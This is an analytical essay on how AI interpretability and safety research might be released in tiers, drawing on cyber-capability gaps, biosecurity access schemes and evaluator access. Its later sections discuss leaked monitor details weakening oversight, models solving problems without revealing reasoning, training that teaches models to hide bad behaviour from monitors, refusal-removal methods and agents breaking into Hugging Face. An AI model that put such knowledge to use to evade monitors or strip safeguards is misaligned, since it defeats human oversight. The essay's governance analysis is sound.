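The smaller the gap between open and closed models, the less time anyone has to prepare for what open models will be able to do. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

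The strongest open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model from November 2025. A long run cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. Safeguards on the open models barely interfered with the tests.

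The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached similar results, finding that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February in hacking and one from December 2025 overall.

Neither estimate shows how quickly open models would catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* placed it roughly at the frontier on tests of independent coding. By late summer, then, the gap had closed on some tasks but not on turning flaws into working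 attacks, the step that matters most to an attacker.

Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and planned to release the weights two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Two weeks is a short time for defenders, since PHP's maintainers needed 71 days to fix one group of flaws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art. OpenAI sells competing models, but that does not affect whether his concern is valid.

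Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can also understate marginal risk, because it compares what the models can do and ignores who can use them unobserved. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain more from a fairly strong model they can run privately than from a stronger one whose developer monitors its use. A closed model is a poor baseline for a criminal who could never register with OpenAI or Anthropic. Somebody who could reliably get around a closed model's safeguards would gain much less from the open one.

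In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low, partly because they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By August 2026 that assumption was much less certain, and anyone relying on the 2024 judgment would need to repeat the assessment.

### Interpretability tools for open models

The marginal harm of a tool that reads or steers an open-weight model is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with the public weights and published methods of altering the model. Wallace and colleagues could already remove nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals by retraining it, so a new tool for removing refusals would mainly make the job easier. Even that can matter, as the rapid growth in the number of altered models suggests.

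How much a tool adds also depends on what limits the model. In biology, much of the gain from retraining gpt-oss came from ending its refusals and teaching it to use a browser. In the hacking tests, the model never refused. It failed because it managed time badly, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. A tool that switched off refusals could therefore have improved its performance somewhat in biology but would have done almost nothing for hacking. A tool that made the model more persistent might have helped a hacker more, although few reviewers would consider it a way around safeguards.

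Worst-case testing can give a rough upper limit on what a steering vector could unlock. If a well-funded team using OpenAI's best training methods could not bring a model to "High" capability, a steering vector probably could not either. The limit is uncertain because Wallace and colleagues had small training sets and fairly simple tools, so they may have missed some of what the model could do. It also applies only to how capable the altered model becomes, not to how many people can make one.

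Researchers who build these tools cannot recall a model's weights, so they are right to treat the weights as available. But a model's release does not prove that anyone found it safe. Its developer may have compared it only with the previous open model, or may not have tested it for misuse at all. A group releasing a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B and a group releasing one for GLM-5.3 could both truthfully write that the model was already public, but Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that can do little harm, while GLM-5.3 finds software flaws about as well as the best closed models of its time.

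## How release tiers work and who decides

A team with a new tool for a model like GLM-5.3 can do more than post the tool or keep it. It could publish the method and hold back the trained file, or give the file only to people it has checked. Each such arrangement is a release tier, and anyone setting one up has to decide four things:

1. What is in the tier. The paper, the code, the trained files and the raw results can all go to different people.
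2. Who may see it, and what they must show or sign first.
3. Who decides, both about the contents and about each applicant.
4. When somebody reviews the decision, either on a date or after a particular event.

Announcements of tiered releases usually cover what is being released and who can get it. Goodfire, for example, published a filtered sparse autoencoder and offered the unfiltered one to safety researchers who asked. It is easier to be vague about who decides and when the decision will be reviewed, and this vagueness causes much of the trouble with tiers.

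### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI tried a simple form of tiered release in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. In February it published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and held back the others because it feared people would use them to mass-produce misleading text. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, it gave a few outside groups early access so they could study misuse and detection.

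Staged release works only if nobody else can supply the version still held back. OpenAI had published the model's design and described how it gathered the training text. By August, the two students at Brown University had used this information to build their own copy of the largest version. In September, the software company Salesforce published a language model of about the same size. By November, OpenAI was withholding something people could get elsewhere. OpenAI had also made every decision itself, so a researcher who thought the delay was too long or too short had nobody to appeal to.

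OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 was a weak model, so its uneventful release is weak evidence of whether staging would have contained a dangerous one.

The students had to do the rebuilding themselves, but AI agents may soon do it for anyone who asks. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether coding agents can recreate these tools from limited published information. If they can, withholding a tool may protect very little. Whoever sets a tier therefore has to judge the public part by what a capable reader or their AI agent could rebuild from it.

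### A ladder for safety research

A fuller design comes from Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, wants safety researchers to publish as much as possible but would allow exceptions for dangerous information and trade secrets. The proposal arranges these on a four-level ladder:

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
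| L0: Public | Code, data, tests and overall results |
| L1: Public with redactions | The same, minus any prompts, weights or attack details that would add to someone's capability, with the reason on record |
| L2: Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted people who want to repeat or attack the work |
| L3: Delayed release | The fact that something exists and why it is private now, and the material itself once risks fall or defences exist |

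Delayed release is about when material is published, and the other levels are about who can see it, so a file can be on two levels at once. For example, a team could give it to vetted researchers now and publish it in a year. The ladder also has no level for material that should stay private permanently.

Navaie worries that exceptions could become a cover for "selective opacity", and so would require a committee to approve each restriction. The committee would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. Where the knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but it would still need a named external reviewer if the research claimed to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For research used to justify deploying a model, Navaie wants a standing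 body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve experiments on people.

The members complete and sign a template with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible that is, and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk.
4. Which level of the ladder applies.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering.

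An incomplete case for restricting research is a reason to refuse the restriction, and the research should then be published. If a restriction is approved, a public log records its level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the committee members who signed. Critics can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee hears the challenge, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the original decision.

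This is only a proposal. Navaie has tried out the wider code's scoring system on eight published papers, which shows that raters can apply it fairly consistently but not how a committee would behave. The lead researcher, who may have the most to gain from the outcome, sits on a committee that can have as few as three members. On appeal, up to half the panel could be people who made the original decision.

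The committee reviews only restrictions, which leaves a larger gap around prior publication. A team that decides its output is already public and posts everything never has to fill in the template, even though the template's first three parts cover exactly what the prior-publication test leaves out. A laboratory that adopted the ladder could close the gap by requiring the template for any sensitive release that relies on prior publication.

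### The protein-design files

A tiered scheme is already running in biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In computer studies, Microsoft researchers found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that the software did not recognise them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team worked in confidence for ten months with partners including DNA companies and biosecurity organisations, then waited to publish until patches were in wide use. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2025. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the patches greatly improved detection of the rewritten proteins most likely to work.

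The team then had to decide how much of its data and code to release. Its files recorded which sequences had got past the screening software, and that information was not public, even though the team could have argued that anyone could generate similar sequences with the open-source design tools. The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some urged full publication so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint.

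The team settled on tiers managed by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. The tiers range from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement tailored to what they will receive. The scheme allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risks subside, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes it was the first leading journal to do so.

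Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and few academic groups could do the same. For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed an unnamed organisation whose description closely matches IBBIS. The organisation said resources were a key challenge because its staff would have to verify every user and lawyers might have to check the agreements.

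Microsoft's announcement gives no figures for requests or refusals, which is understandable because the scheme was only just opening. IBBIS could publish these figures every year without revealing anything about the files. This would help outsiders judge whether the committee ever refuses requests, and whether it turns away people with good reasons for access.

The provision for declassification is vaguer than Navaie's fifth question because it gives no date, and somebody has to judge "when risks subside". A follow-up study shows the difficulty of that judgment. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut the rewritten sequences into short fragments, as a customer might to avoid attention. Two of the four patched tools still detected fragments well below the length that American guidance then required, and updated versions of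 the other two did better than before. The article also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that current design tools may not produce proteins that both function and evade the patched software.

That is fairly good evidence that the risk has fallen. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and they placed the new data with IBBIS as well. Their caution is reasonable, although the same argument could keep the files closed indefinitely. They published charts of each tool's performance, identifying the tools only by number, but withheld about 870,000 fragments and each tool's results for them. Readers can therefore see how well screening works without getting a collection of sequences to try.

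IBBIS is also not entirely independent of the research whose data it controls. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists an IBBIS staff member among the contributors, alongside people from DNA companies and developers of screening software. None of this suggests bad faith, and it makes sense for people who understand the files to look after them. But a scientist who wanted to use the data to show that the study was wrong would have to apply to a body that helped produce the study, and Microsoft describes no way to appeal.

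### Risk levels and kinds of access

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They separate how dangerous a tool is from how much of it a user receives, two questions that the other designs treat as one. A user might download the whole model, with its code, data and weights, or only send it requests through a service the developer hosts.

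| Risk level | Example | Who may have the whole model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Very low | Predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: Low | General model of many proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: Medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
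| 4: High | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

The checks get stricter with each level. If requesters only have to be identifiable and legitimate, they need little more than a working email address and a connection to a relevant institution or group. If they must also have a reason for access, they might show identification or join a video call, and point to publications or conference talks. If they must have a specific project, the developer might check funding documents or contact a colleague.

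A hosted tool needs lighter checks on users because the developer can watch for odd requests and keep safeguards in place, which it can't do once users have the files. Hosting can also reach more people because users don't need powerful computers or much technical skill. Neuronpedia already lets visitors run interpretability tools in a browser. A laboratory could offer a sensitive sparse autoencoder this way and switch off its most harmful features for people it had not checked. Visitors could still download the underlying open-weight model, so this would control only what the tool adds.

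Prior publication is one of several considerations in the NTI framework. Carter and Butchello would rate a tool as riskier if its developer trained it on new experimental data that nobody else has, or if it can produce designs unlike anything known or works across many organisms. A tool built from public data might therefore get a lower rating, but only after someone had considered what it could do.

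Carter and Butchello found that many organisations assigned ratings ad hoc and with little guidance. RAND has drafted a two-part assessment for research findings because many institutions have no systematic way of deciding what to disclose. Interpretability researchers have even less guidance than biologists, who can borrow from decades of work on laboratory safety.

### Five outputs, placed twice

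The table below shows two possible placements on Navaie's ladder for an invented example of each of the five kinds of interpretability output. The middle column is based only on a strict reading of the prior-publication test, so anything new stays private. The last column is based on marginal harm, how severe that harm could be, and how much the output would help defenders.

| Output | Prior-publication test alone | Marginal harm, severity and defensive value |
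|---|---|---|
| Tidier code for a published way of training sparse autoencoders | Public | Public |
| Unfiltered, labelled autoencoder for a leading open-weight model | Public | Filtered version public, full version under controlled access |
| Confirmation, with a ready-made program, that a known way of disabling refusals works on a much stronger model | Public | Delayed, then published without the program |
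| Passage about a dangerous pathogen that an auditor read out of a model, with every fact already in print | Public | Passage under controlled access, the discovery of it public |
| Layers and thresholds of a closed model's deception monitor | Withheld | Existence and error rates public, details under controlled access |

Both approaches would publish the training code, which helps honest researchers a good deal while giving little help to misusers. If the method had been new, the prior-publication test would have kept it private unnecessarily, because being new would not have made it dangerous.

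The autoencoder passes the "already public" test because the weights and the training method are both public. But the finished file would mostly help people who couldn't make their own, and they could do more harm with it on a leading model than on a small one. Most researchers can work with the filtered version, and those who study harmful features can apply for the rest. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the full version could reasonably be public too.

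The refusal finding appears to repeat the 2024 result, but it is also an idea hazard because it shows that the method still works on a stronger model. Controlled access would probably not keep a one-sentence finding from spreading, so delaying publication is more realistic. Developers could use the delay to test their unreleased models. The team would leave out the ready-made program, which would mostly help people who could not write one.

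The deciding reason to restrict the pathogen passage is how severe an incident could be. In the earlier invented example, a packaged tool added 0.07 expected incidents among 10,000 interested people. Suppose that only 100 people are interested in the passage, that it raises the share who could act on it by one percentage point, and that each capable person again has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident. The passage then adds 0.0001 expected incidents, 1/700 as many as the tool. But if each incident is 10,000 times as bad, the expected harm is about fourteen times that of the tool. Restricting the exact words has little downside, since the auditor can still tell other developers that such text turned up.

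The prior-publication test is too strict for the monitor. The monitor's thresholds haven't been published, so the test doesn't allow sharing them with anyone. Yet sharing them with three outside evaluators would add almost no risk and would give the public an independent check on the monitor. Error rates can be published unless they reveal a particular gap.

A different reviewer might move some of these examples up or down a level. The disagreement would be about who is interested, what they can do and how bad the result could be, and people can at least look for evidence on those points.

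### What a restriction costs

Every tier above the public one turns away some honest people. Let $H$ be the marginal harm of full publication and $b$ the share of it that a restriction would prevent. Let $B$ be the benefit of full publication to honest users and $l$ the share of that benefit the restriction would lose. Restricting is worthwhile only if

$$bH > lB$$

Suppose requiring an application form would prevent 90% of the harm but lose 30% of the benefit. The requirement is then justified if the harm is more than a third of the benefit. If people could rebuild the withheld part so easily that the form prevented only 45% of the harm, the harm would have to be more than two-thirds of the benefit.

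Some of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed stressed that legitimacy checks need to be flexible, because they tend to favour well-known, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An institutional email address would be an especially poor test in interpretability, where many researchers are independent. One interviewee also said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

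Researchers who build tools have their own reasons to avoid tiers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) was written by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion and tenure committees. Persuading such committees to value open-source software took years, and most would still not regard a restricted release as a meaningful contribution. A small laboratory would also have to keep a hosted service running long after its grant ended. Some developers bypass journals and post their models on their own websites, as Anthony Gitter told the National Academies, so a tier that only journals enforce would not cover them.

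Delaying access to research can also do harm. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that a proposed five-level system for controlling access to pathogen data might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including studies of how mutations helped it enter cells and escape antibodies. Those studies mattered most in the first months, when a committee would have had the least time to vet applicants. The same problem could arise on a smaller scale when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used AI monitor.

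### Gatekeepers with something to sell

A company that restricts access for safety may also be protecting a product, and outsiders often cannot distinguish the two motives. In 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but did not release the code. Outsiders could use the model only through a website that allowed ten predictions a day. A reviewer of the paper asked repeatedly for the code and did not get it.

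Carter and Butchello report that Google DeepMind now lets academics and other noncommercial users download the weights, while everyone else has to use the hosted version. Commercial interests explain this distinction better than security does, since a biologist at a drug company is no more likely to make a weapon than one at a university. Carter and Butchello note that companies' decisions about access often involve security as well as commercial interests, and a single restriction can serve both.

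The conflict of interest is greater when the research concerns the developer's own safety measures. A developer that decides who may see the details of its monitor also controls who could discover that the monitor works poorly. Navaie's public log would help, because the developer would have to name a threat and sign the entry. A rule that someone outside the company chooses the evaluators would also help.

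### Evidence without capability

Ajeya Cotra of METR makes the broadest case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. The field still lacks agreed methods for measuring that risk, so she thinks outside investigators should produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

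Cotra gives three reasons for public disclosure. Companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from rapid progress than company staff do, need the evidence to take part in setting standards. And if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers cannot tell a careful investigation from a lenient one.

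All three are reasons against controlled access. A few vetted reviewers can check a result, but they can't spread a good practice through the industry or let a sceptic in another country reach a different conclusion. The reviewers also become one more group that everyone else has to trust.

Navaie proposes separating evidence from capability. Drug companies publish trial plans and adverse reactions without publishing how to synthesise the drug, and safety researchers could likewise publish their tests, results and failures while withholding whatever would aid misuse. Cotra's own practice is similar. In its report on how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR described its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts or code. Cotra considers some redaction unavoidable but thinks a careful reader can still interpret the incident about as well as she can.

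The separation works well for much interpretability research. Anthropic could report how often Claude showed internal signs of recognising a test without giving anyone a way to steer Claude. Similarly, a team could withhold a steering file but publish how often it defeated a model's safeguards, on which tests, and compared with what baseline.

It works less well when the evidence is itself the capability. A reader can check a short description of a model's refusals only by trying it, and anyone who can try it can also use it. If the team publishes only a success rate, readers have to trust the team, which is what Cotra wants to avoid. The best substitute is probably to have two or three outside groups that the team did not choose repeat the work under controlled access and publish the results under their own names. Such checks are rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found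 none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim.

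## How tiers should change as AI systems grow more capable

A committee that assigns an interpretability output to a release tier has to judge it against current AI models and the people who can use them, and both change within months. Better models make an old public finding more dangerous, which is a reason for more secrecy. But AI agents make scattered material easier to assemble, AI researchers rediscover withheld results sooner, and defenders get better tools, which are reasons for less secrecy.

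### Old findings and better models

The 2024 finding about refusal could become more dangerous even if the published text never changes. A person who used it that year got a model that would answer harmful questions but often had limited knowledge. If the method also works on a stronger model, the same effort produces better answers. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade association techUK, lists knowledge of chemistry and biology well beyond PhD level among the advances and lower barriers for malicious actors among the risks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems, so the trend does not depend on one unusual model.

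As AI systems grow more capable, general methods are the main concern, because a method for altering models also works on models released later. A sparse autoencoder trained for Llama 3.1 8B works only on that model, whose knowledge is fixed, so it matters less each year as better models overtake it. A committee that considers only today's risk will tend to restrict the trained tool and publish the method, since the tool takes less skill to use, but the method may do more harm over several years.

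### Agents that search and assemble

Practical obscurity protects less as AI agents do more of the work of finding scattered material and making it usable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's agents perform research tasks that staff give them. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Staff also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the improvement.

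Reading a few papers, writing the missing code and getting it to run on a downloaded model can easily take that long. So a clear new write-up of a method scattered across several papers helps someone with a capable agent less than it used to.

A packaged tool still adds something, because agents do some tasks badly and some agents will refuse others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a finished model. Software that reads or changes activations has to work inside that kind of code, so a packaged tool may spare people work that their agents cannot do. A closed model may also decline to assemble a dangerous method, in which case agents help only people who have an altered open-weight model or a way around the closed model's safeguards.

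Agents also make mistakes. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematics has formal proofs and expert readers to catch such errors. But a novice whose agent has pieced together a method from ten papers may not know whether it is sound, and publication of that method by a respected laboratory would remove the doubt.

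### The 10,000 people again

In the invented example, a packaged version of a published method raised the share of 10,000 interested people who could misuse it from 1% to 8%, and each able person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious incident. Now let models improve until that chance is 1 in 1,000, and let AI help raise the share who can act without the package to 7%. The marginal-harm formula gives these results, with each change also shown alone:

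| | Chance of an incident per able person | Able without the package | Able with it | Incidents the release adds | Total incidents after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 8% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Better models only | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| More AI help only | 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 8% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Both | 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 8% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With both changes, seven in eight of the people who could use the package could manage without it, up from one in eight. The author can say "this is already public" with much more justification, but the release now adds 0.1 expected incidents, up from 0.07.

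This result is sensitive to the numbers. The danger from each able person rose tenfold and the uplift shrank to a seventh, so the added harm rose by about 43%. If AI help had raised the unaided share to 7.5%, the release would add only 0.05 incidents, fewer than it did originally. If agents had also made the package easier to use, so that 12% of people could manage with it, the release would add 0.5. The uplift trials in biology were far too imprecise to measure such shares to within half a percentage point, so an author can't assume that added harm either rises or falls with capability.

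### How long a secret lasts

Withholding a result protects people only until somebody else finds and publishes it. In software, three teams reported the underlying cause of PHP's worst flaw within two weeks of each other. AI probably shortens that time in interpretability too, but there is little direct evidence for this. OpenAI listed "independent rediscovery of known results" among the ways GPT-5 had helped scientists, but it chose those cases as illustrations, not as a systematic sample.

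There is better evidence that AI research in general has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks. According to The Rundown AI, the evaluators put the rate at 1.9 times the historical one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If rediscovery sped up by the same factor, keeping a result secret would give developers a little over six months to prepare where it once gave them twelve. This is only a rough guide, because improving a model's scores differs from rediscovering an unpublished result.

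Withholding a more dangerous package can prevent less harm if another group will publish the same package sooner. Suppose the chances in the example are yearly and another group will eventually publish. In the original version of the example, if the other group takes two years, withholding the package prevents 0.14 expected incidents. In the later version, if it takes three months, withholding prevents only 0.025, even though each month of secrecy prevents more harm than before.

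Withholding a file or an idea delays others, and agents probably shorten that delay more for files than for ideas. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised their agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. A team that publishes its finding but withholds its code is therefore withholding the part that agents can rebuild soonest. This difference may not last. The same researchers said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

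### What defenders gain

Safeguards on closed models have improved. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours in one model generation, a roughly 40-fold increase. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

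Companies have also automated the search for weaknesses. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met the goal with an automated system on 6 October, nearly three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* has launched a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects whose maintainers opt in.

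These gains favour looser tiers for findings about closed models, because a defender with good tools can quickly fix a published weakness. However, a company whose own system can find weaknesses as well as hundreds of outsiders could has less need of other people's papers. Smaller developers without such a system need the information more, and a committee could give them priority for controlled access. The gains matter much less for open-weight models, because Anthropic's filters don't apply to someone running an altered model at home.

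### Monitors that read internals

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of that evidence has come from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In one test, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. No model tested earlier had got beyond problems of about six minutes,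 according to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models are also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

Lindsey (2026) describes the same trend at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to build monitors that inspect activations directly.

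The more a developer depends on monitors that read a model's activations, the more damage a leak of their details can do. Suppose a developer runs two independent monitors, one reading the model's reasoning and the other its activations, and each catches 80% of bad actions. Together they miss 4%. If a leak halved the activation monitor's success rate, they would miss 12%. If the model's reasoning then became less revealing, so that the reasoning monitor caught only 40%, the pair would miss 12% without the leak and 36% with it. The leak would therefore let through 24 more bad actions in every hundred, up from eight when the reasoning was more revealing. Real monitors are less independent than these, so the figures are only illustrative.

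Outside checking becomes more valuable for the same reason. If an evaluator found a blind spot in the activation monitor, and fixing it raised the monitor's success rate from 80% to 90%, the share of bad actions missed would fall from 4% to 2% in the earlier situation and from 12% to 6% in the later one.

A developer could also make a monitor unreliable unintentionally. If a company trains a model until the monitor stops raising alarms, the model may have learned only to hide its bad behaviour from the monitor. Many safety researchers therefore want to keep interpretability out of training altogether, so that they can test the model with tools it was not trained against. The online essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues for studying the practice before forbidding it. It suggests that auditors could probably replace a monitor that stayed fixed during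 training, but that training against one that researchers kept updating would eventually make the model hard to monitor at all. Any developer can train against a monitor whose full details are public, so an auditor has good reason to keep a few monitors private.

The same essay questions how much there is to protect. Its author knows of no trustworthy lie detector, and thinks researchers have not yet shown that model internals matter for anything except detecting misuse. If a monitor does not work, keeping it secret protects only its developer's reputation. AISI reached a similar view of the newer methods in May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concluded that these methods were not yet mature enough to make up for what developers stand to lose elsewhere. It also warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed, because developers do not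 routinely track many of the relevant properties.

So the details should go only to people who can check them. Companies have begun to arrange this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic chose this over simply publishing because some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Goodfire and METR, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

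Giving evaluators access does not guarantee that the public learns much. METR assessed how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic and could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a different concern from misuse. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

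### Tighten or loosen?

The case for tightening tiers as capability grows is straightforward. In the later version of the example, the release adds more incidents than it did before, and mistakes do more harm because each person able to misuse the release is more dangerous. A committee that was relaxed about a tool in 2024 because models were weak no longer has that reason.

The case for loosening starts from the other column of the table. Withholding the package in the later version leaves 0.7 of the 0.8 expected incidents in place. If publication also helped defenders to prevent some share $d$ of all incidents, release would do no net harm once

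$$0.8 \times (1 - d) = 0.7$$

which gives $d$ = 12.5%. In the original example the defenders would have had to prevent 87.5%. As more people become able to act without a release, even a modest benefit to defenders can justify it. Cotra's argument that safety standards cannot rest on opaque judgment points the same way, since companies will be asking the public to trust more important judgments.

Whether the case for loosening or tightening is stronger depends on what defenders could do with the output. A description of a blind spot shared by several closed models' monitors might well help their developers prevent an eighth of the incidents. A one-click program for altering an open-weight model would help hardly any potential victims prevent an incident, so the case for tightening is stronger for such tools. Many outputs can be split, with the finding moved to a looser tier and the finished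 tool to a stricter one.

### What waiting is worth

A team that withholds a file can still release it later, but release is permanent. A simple comparison of benefit and harm therefore undervalues waiting, provided the team learns something in the meantime.

Consider a team that thinks its tool is probably safe. It sees an 80% chance that the tool does one unit of good a year and a 20% chance that it does three units of harm a year, and it looks five years ahead. Releasing the tool at once has an expected value of

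$$5 \times (0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 3) = 1.0$$

If a year's study could reveal which is the case, and the team released only a safe tool, the expected value would be

$$4 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$$

So the team should wait, even though releasing the tool immediately looked worthwhile. But if the team learns nothing during the year and releases the tool anyway, the value is only 0.8, and it would have done better to release immediately. The value is also 0.8 if another group publishes the same tool at the end of the year, regardless of what the study found.

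The fact that publication cannot be undone is therefore a good reason to delay it briefly while researchers answer a particular question, such as whether a method still works on the next generation of models. It is a poor reason for an open-ended delay, especially as other researchers become able to rediscover withheld findings faster. Withholding research can also do permanent damage. If a company deploys a model with a flaw that an unpublished paper would have revealed, publishing the paper later will not undo any harm the model has already caused.

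### Rules for revising a tier

The simplest rule is to give each restriction an expiry date. The restriction ends on that day unless somebody makes the case for it again, so a committee cannot keep a file closed by forgetting about it. Navaie's ladder includes a review date or condition, while the IBBIS scheme allows declassification without setting a date. Cotra considers it hard to put confident limits on AI risk even a few months ahead, and the success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled in seven months, so a review every five years would be of little use. A review every six months might suit a large laboratory, though a small one could struggle to find reviewers. The main weakness of an expiry date is that it does not change with events, and a much stronger open-weight model could appear the day before a restriction ends. For outputs that could contribute to very serious harm, it would be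 safer to require a new decision on that date than to publish the file automatically.

Anthropic's safety roadmap shows how to make changes to tiers visible, although it doesn't govern the release of research. When the company completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old version to a public archive with its original wording, target date and outcome. A laboratory could keep the same kind of record for its tiers without revealing the research in them.

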